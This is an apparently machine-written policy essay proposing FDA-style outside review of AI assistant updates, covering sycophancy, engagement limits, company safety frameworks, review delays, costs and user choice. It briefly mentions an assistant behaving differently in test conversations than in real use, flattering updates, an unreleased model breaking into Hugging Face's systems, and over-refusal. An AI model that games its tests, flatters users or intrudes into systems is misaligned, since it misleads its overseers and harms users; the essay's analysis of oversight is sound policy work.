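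Nine days after the Axios report, OpenAI began rolling out its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The two events may be unrelated, and a persuasion test might well have missed flattery. But terms of service restrict what customers do with a model, so they don't stop a company from training it to be more agreeable. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz also criticized OpenAI's revised safety framework for covering only specific, named harms that are measurable and severe. An assistant that gradually becomes more flattering could easily fall outside that framework.

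An outside reviewer should therefore choose which behaviors to limit, starting by examining how the company selects its updates. If the company favors versions that bring people back more often, the plan should limit ways of doing this that go against users' interests, such as discouraging people from ending a conversation. If it trains on thumbs-up ratings, the plan should limit flattery. The company would have to disclose its internal measures of success, including any new ones it adopts.

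### Changes labeled minor

If an assistant's developer classifies its own changes, as device makers do, it may label important ones as minor. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that companies could game such a system. It notes that aviation companies have underreported changes to avoid costs such as retraining, and cites Boeing's 737 MAX, whose flawed flight control system led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

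An assistant's developer has many more changes to classify, and nobody could review them all. The developer could log every change, including those it considers trivial, and let the reviewer examine a random sample. Suppose it labels 200 changes as minor in a year, and 10 of those labels are wrong. A random sample of 40 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 10. If the reviewer found one, they could examine the rest of the log.

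Records also help with enforcement. AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024), a summary of discussions among experts on the FDA, drugs and AI, says that record-keeping duties provide "legal hooks" for action after the fact. A regulator could punish a false entry without having to prove that the update harmed anyone.

Classifying too many changes as major would cause unnecessary reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that any legal threshold for audits be easy to revise, noting that the amount of initial training, which regulators once used as a sign of risk, proved a poor guide. For example, it suggests letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly. This could work for updates too, provided the regulator published each exemption and the reason for it.

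### Secret plans

The FDA can demand clinical trial data and sometimes a company's internal emails, but after approval it releases only a summary. The developer of an AI assistant could claim that its pass marks are trade secrets, in which case users would know that a plan exists but not what it permits.

Very little of an assistant plan needs to be secret. The company could publish the behavioral limits, the baseline's scores, each update's results and the number of failed attempts, while the reviewer kept the current test conversations private. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, offers a useful rule for anything else a company wants to withhold. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each redaction in its public risk reports and to try to give a brief reason. An outside organization that reviews a report also comments publicly on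 whether the redactions were justified.

### Dependence on the company's data

A regulator can enforce every rule and still miss the problem if it sees only what a company chooses to show it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognized the tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI assistant could similarly pass its tests by behaving differently in test conversations than in real ones, even if nobody intended it to.

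Regulators can also depend on industry for advice. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that around a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, and that the agency regularly waived its rule against their participation because it needed their expertise. The consulting firm McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while drug companies were paying the firm to help them sell opioids.

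Testing the public app from ordinary accounts would reduce this dependence for much of an assistant's behavior. To learn who came back more often after an update, or what happened to users over the following months, the reviewer would still need the company's usage data and A/B test results, including results for versions the company decided not to release. Employees should also be able to contact the reviewer directly, since some at OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o update's sycophancy before its release.

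### How companies have treated their own rules

AI companies already have voluntary rules on when to reassess their models for catastrophic risks, and their record with these rules gives some idea of how they would treat an assistant plan. But companies have some interest in preventing a catastrophe even without rules, whereas greater engagement can bring in money every day. They would therefore probably find it harder to keep complying with limits on engagement.

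Anthropic's early policy required evaluations every three months. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late and says the extra time allowed for better tests. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic disclosed it. But a company that misses a deadline under an outside plan shouldn't be able to double the time allowed.

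Anthropic revised the policy seven more times between March 2025 and July 2026, including a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of with each new model. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analyzed publicly. Releasing an equally capable but more flattering version would not trigger a separate analysis.

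Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if two conditions hold. The company must have concluded that a model in the report can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and its leaders or its oversight trust must judge that the public version omits important information. The trust can also request a review in other cases. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision on whether to go ahead.

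Anthropic has sometimes done more than its triggers required. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that the model was safe. Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that the threshold had been crossed. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, because it had promised one for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is evidence of good faith, but it also shows how much depended on Anthropic's own judgment.

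Anthropic says it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) because of a collective action problem: if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that honesty about such constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

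OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides. Fortune reported that under the April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

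In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the finding, changed several safety practices and began rewriting its safety framework. The threshold clearly had some effect, and the new rules may be stricter, but OpenAI was rewriting the rules while one of its models was approaching their highest threshold.

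Legal requirements have not yet extended these frameworks to everyday harm. OpenAI's May 2026 framework, written to meet its legal duties, covers catastrophic risks under California law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. Under both companies' frameworks, an update could make an assistant much better at keeping people talking without triggering a reassessment.

### What a company could do without a new law

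A company could adopt several of the remedies immediately by publishing its behavioral limits, logging every change, and giving an outside reviewer the power to block updates. Anthropic's policy has sensible criteria for choosing a reviewer. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must not depend entirely on AI companies for its income. It can publish its criticisms as long as it protects confidential information.

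The company might fear losing users to a more flattering rival. Anthropic's policy includes some commitments that apply only if Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A company could similarly announce which limits on engagement it would accept if its main competitors did too. This would require little of the company and would make it harder for each company to blame the others. The limits may also hurt business less than companies expect, since participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found an especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

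Outside researchers need access to company data to check whether the limits cover the right behavior and whether users are doing worse over time. A contract can provide that access, as when OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about mental health conversations. But a company that shares data voluntarily can choose which data to share and stop when the findings become embarrassing. To study companies that are unwilling to share data, researchers need a legal right to it.

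Only law can bind an unwilling company. A statute would have to require companies to seek review, let the regulator refuse an update, penalize false records and protect employees who report violations. *Who Can Say No?* treats voluntary contracts as a way to build expertise and expectations in the meantime. Even before legislators act, a settlement of the states' lawsuits against OpenAI could also require outside review of that company's updates.

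## What would review cost in speed and user choice?

Review would take time even if companies couldn't mislead the reviewer, and people would keep using the old version in the meantime. The loss of speed and choice depends mostly on how long each review takes and how many changes need one.

### Reviews take months, and new versions arrive monthly

Device makers pay the FDA fees, and in return the agency commits to review deadlines. For a 510(k), its goal is to decide 95% of submissions within 90 "FDA days", which exclude time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions. FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) shows that the agency met this deadline for about 98% of the fiscal year 2025 submissions it has decided so far. But makers waited 141 days on average, including about 66 days they took to answer questions.

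The report has no separate figure for AI devices. The average was 150 days in the radiology office, which handles many of them. De Novo reviews took 278 days.

Reviews may be getting slower. MedTech Dive cites an analysis by the investment bank BTIG that put the average 510(k) clearance time at about 156 days in the first half of 2026. For fiscal year 2024, the FDA missed its goal for total review time, which includes time taken by the maker. A draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would lower that goal from 128 days to 112, according to MedTech Dive.

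ChatGPT changes much faster than this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) has entries on 128 dates from November 2025 through October 2026. Most concern features such as file storage and payment methods, but on 11 dates, or about once every 33 days, OpenAI changed the default chat model or its personality. Six of these changes were new models and five were revisions. Including changes to other chat models, memory, routing and voice, and retirements of old models, raises the total to about 38 dates.

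These counts are minimums because OpenAI keeps a separate log of model changes and both logs are incomplete. For instance, the separate log omits the June 2026 revision of GPT-5.5 Instant.

OpenAI replaced five of the six new default models before the year ended, and the longest any of those five remained the default was 93 days. At the FDA's average pace, each would still have been under review when its successor was ready.

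### How many changes would need re-review

The number of re-reviews depends on how much the assistant plan allows. Under a narrow plan, OpenAI could revise its current model and adjust tone, format and thinking time without re-review, but it would need re-review for new models, new ways of contacting users, and significant changes to memory, routing or safeguards.

By a rough count, 20 of the year's changes would have needed re-review under this plan. They include the six default models, eight other chat or voice models, four changes to memory, routing or safeguards, and two changes involving "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. OpenAI launched dots in September 2026 and a month later began letting them text users unprompted, much like the invented feature in the example plan.

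A broad plan would also cover new models if OpenAI trained them by the agreed methods and they passed every behavioral limit. That would leave about six re-reviews: the two involving dots, automatic memory updates, a system that predicts whether a user is under 18, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time, and the August update that did worse on self-harm. The number could be higher, because a new reward signal would also need re-review and the log rarely includes training details.

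The table shows the average number of reviews that would be in progress at once. The 30-day column approximates the recent pace of Special 510(k)s for AI devices.

| Plan | Re-reviews a year | In progress at once, at 141 days each | In progress at once, at 30 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, every such change reviewed | About 40 | 15 | 3 |
| Narrow | About 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Broad | About 6 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |

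A broad plan with 30-day reviews looks workable, but most new models would reach the public based on test results alone, so the tests would have to be good.

### Good changes would wait too

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. A 141-day review would have delayed that update until late February 2026, and people in distress would have used the less capable version until then.

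A reviewer can't always identify such updates from the company's description. OpenAI presented the June 2026 revision of GPT-5.5 Instant as an improvement in advice, planning and shopping, but it also scored much better on the company's self-harm test, as described earlier. If only updates labeled as safety fixes could skip the queue, this one would have had to wait.

Whether review is worth the delay depends on how often the changes are harmful. Suppose a reviewer takes 30 days over each change and catches every harmful one, which would otherwise have stayed in use for 60 days. If one change in ten is harmful, reviewing ten prevents 60 days of harm but delays the nine good ones by 30 days each, which loses 270 days of benefit. Review is then worthwhile only if a harmful change does at least 4.5 times as much damage per day as a good one does good. If half the changes are harmful, reviewing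 ten prevents 300 days of harm and loses 150 days of benefit.

This calculation favors a broad plan that sends only the more suspicious changes to re-review, but it leaves out whether the harm is permanent. If a better assistant arrives a month late, users lose a month of its help, whereas a person who stops taking their medication because an assistant encouraged them to may never recover.

### Fixing first and reviewing afterwards

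Device makers can make some repairs without waiting for the FDA's permission. Under the FDA's separate guidance on when a software change needs a new 510(k), a maker generally doesn't need one for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device, or for a change that only returns the device to the specifications of its most recently cleared version. In both cases the maker documents the change.

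Some other rules let makers act before the FDA finishes its work. To reduce a risk to health, a maker can correct a device already in use, but must generally report the correction within 10 working days of starting it. After premarket approval, a maker can make certain safety improvements, such as strengthening a warning on the label, before the FDA approves them.

A plan for an AI assistant could follow the same pattern. If a security patch to the company's servers left the assistant's answers unchanged, the company would only have to log it. As in the example plan, the company could roll back an update or add a cautionary instruction immediately and have the result tested within days. It could also turn off a feature on the same terms.

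However, a change that a company presents as a fix can also do harm. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini update that was meant to improve the length of the model's answers. Even a rollback can restore old faults, as it did after the April 2025 update, or reopen a security hole that the newer version had closed.

Extra caution can also hurt people. If a company tells its assistant to answer every mention of suicide with only a hotline number, some users will stop confiding in it and may not turn to anyone else. The reviewer should test for excessive refusals as well as for the fault the change was meant to fix. Emergency changes should expire after a few days unless they pass review. A company that made emergency changes every month would probably be using the exception to avoid review, so the plan could cap the number allowed each year.

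### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Some users don't want the new version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and people who liked the older model protested. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because of overwhelming requests from paying customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

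OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and gave users more control over the assistant's tone. In January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT the next month, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune reported that the protests that followed were partly about how cold the newer model seemed.

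That 0.1% probably understates how much people wanted GPT-4o. It appears to be a share of all ChatGPT users, including the many people on free plans who couldn't select the model. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

A change control plan for an assistant would not have forced OpenAI to retire GPT-4o, because such a plan governs changes rather than the continued use of an old version. But it might have blocked the model's return. If GPT-4o had failed a limit on sycophancy, OpenAI would have needed a new review to restore it, however many subscribers asked for it.

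### Would limits override what adults want?

Many of the people who protested had used GPT-4o for months and knew what it was like. Adults may drink, gamble and pay for flattering company, and it isn't obvious why a reviewer should stop them from choosing a flattering chatbot. Researchers also can't yet measure user welfare well, so a reviewer who overrules a user's preference may be wrong about what is good for that user. OpenAI appeals to a similar principle, "treating adults like adults", in its plans for a version of ChatGPT for people over 18.

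One reply is that the limits could apply only to the default, leaving users free to make an informed choice of something else. Few people actively choose the default, and nobody asked for the April 2025 update before it reached them. Limiting the default would therefore restrict what a company can do to its users without asking, not what users can ask for.

Companies already offer some of the necessary settings. Since late 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to choose a style such as Friendly, Candid or Efficient and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. A user could have an affectionate assistant that still points out flaws in a business plan, which may be all many admirers of GPT-4o wanted.

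A person who wants an assistant that never objects is a harder case. A plan could allow this for adults, provided they turn the setting on deliberately after reading a plain description of its effects and can turn it off at any time. The plan would have to bar the company from inferring the choice from memory or thumbs-up ratings, and from repeatedly prompting people to make it. Otherwise a company could move most of its users out of the protected default with a single pop-up.

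This compromise works reasonably well for everyday flattery but poorly for people in crisis. Someone becoming delusional may be the most eager to switch off disagreement and the least able to judge the consequences. The limits on reinforcing delusions or helping with suicide should therefore apply in every mode. Doing so would override some adults' wishes, but the harm is severe and clinicians largely agree on it.

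Companies restrict choice too. In March 2026, OpenAI dropped ChatGPT's "Nerdy" style and moved its users to the default personality. The company generally keeps an old model available for only 90 days after releasing a successor. A change control plan for an AI assistant could protect choice by requiring a minimum notice period before a company withdraws a version, unless that version is dangerous.

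### Small companies would pay more per user

Testing costs about the same whether an assistant has a thousand users or a hundred million. The example plan would need about 82,000 test conversations per update, or 1.6 million a year for 20 updates. If each conversation costs 5 cents to run and grade automatically, and experts check 2% of them at $5 each, the total is about $250,000 a year, before the reviewer's fees. That is half a cent per user for a company with 50 million users and $5 per user for one with 50,000.

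A small company could spend less on review by updating less often, but its product would then improve more slowly than those of its larger rivals. Regulators could instead charge fees in proportion to the number of users and let small companies share test conversations and graders. The FDA charges small device makers lower fees. Since 1997, it has also let accredited outside organizations do the main review of eligible 510(k)s, to try to speed up decisions. Similar organizations could review AI assistants, but companies would be tempted to pick the most lenient one unless the regulator assigned the reviewers.

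Exempting small companies entirely would be risky because some of the most engagement-driven products are companion apps with few users. A better rule would exempt small companies from most of the paperwork and margins but keep the ceilings on severe failures.

### Who would remain uncovered

A plan for ChatGPT would not cover other products that use the same models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) notes that GPT-4o remained available to developers after it left ChatGPT, so another company could build a companion app on it with its own instructions and memory. To protect that app's users, a law would have to require a plan from the company that runs the app as well as from the company that trained the model.

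Models with downloadable weights are harder to control. In August 2025, OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for people who want to run and customize a model on their own equipment. A reviewer could test such a model before its release, but anyone could later retrain it to be more flattering, and OpenAI could not recall the copies. A regulator can require a plan from a business that offers a modified copy to the public, but no plan would cover a person who runs one at home.

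Someone who runs a model on their own computer is less exposed to the problem that a plan addresses. No company is adjusting their copy to bring them back more often, and its weights stay the same until the owner changes them. But the owner might download a version that someone else has already trained to agree with everything.

Strict limits could also push people toward products the rules don't cover. Suppose a limit lowers the share of bad plans an assistant endorses from 12% to 10%, but some users leave for an unregulated rival that endorses 30%. If more than one user in ten leaves, the limit increases the total number of bad endorsements. Regulators would therefore need to track where people go as well as how the covered assistants behave. People who use foreign services that ignore the rules or run their own models would be especially hard to track.
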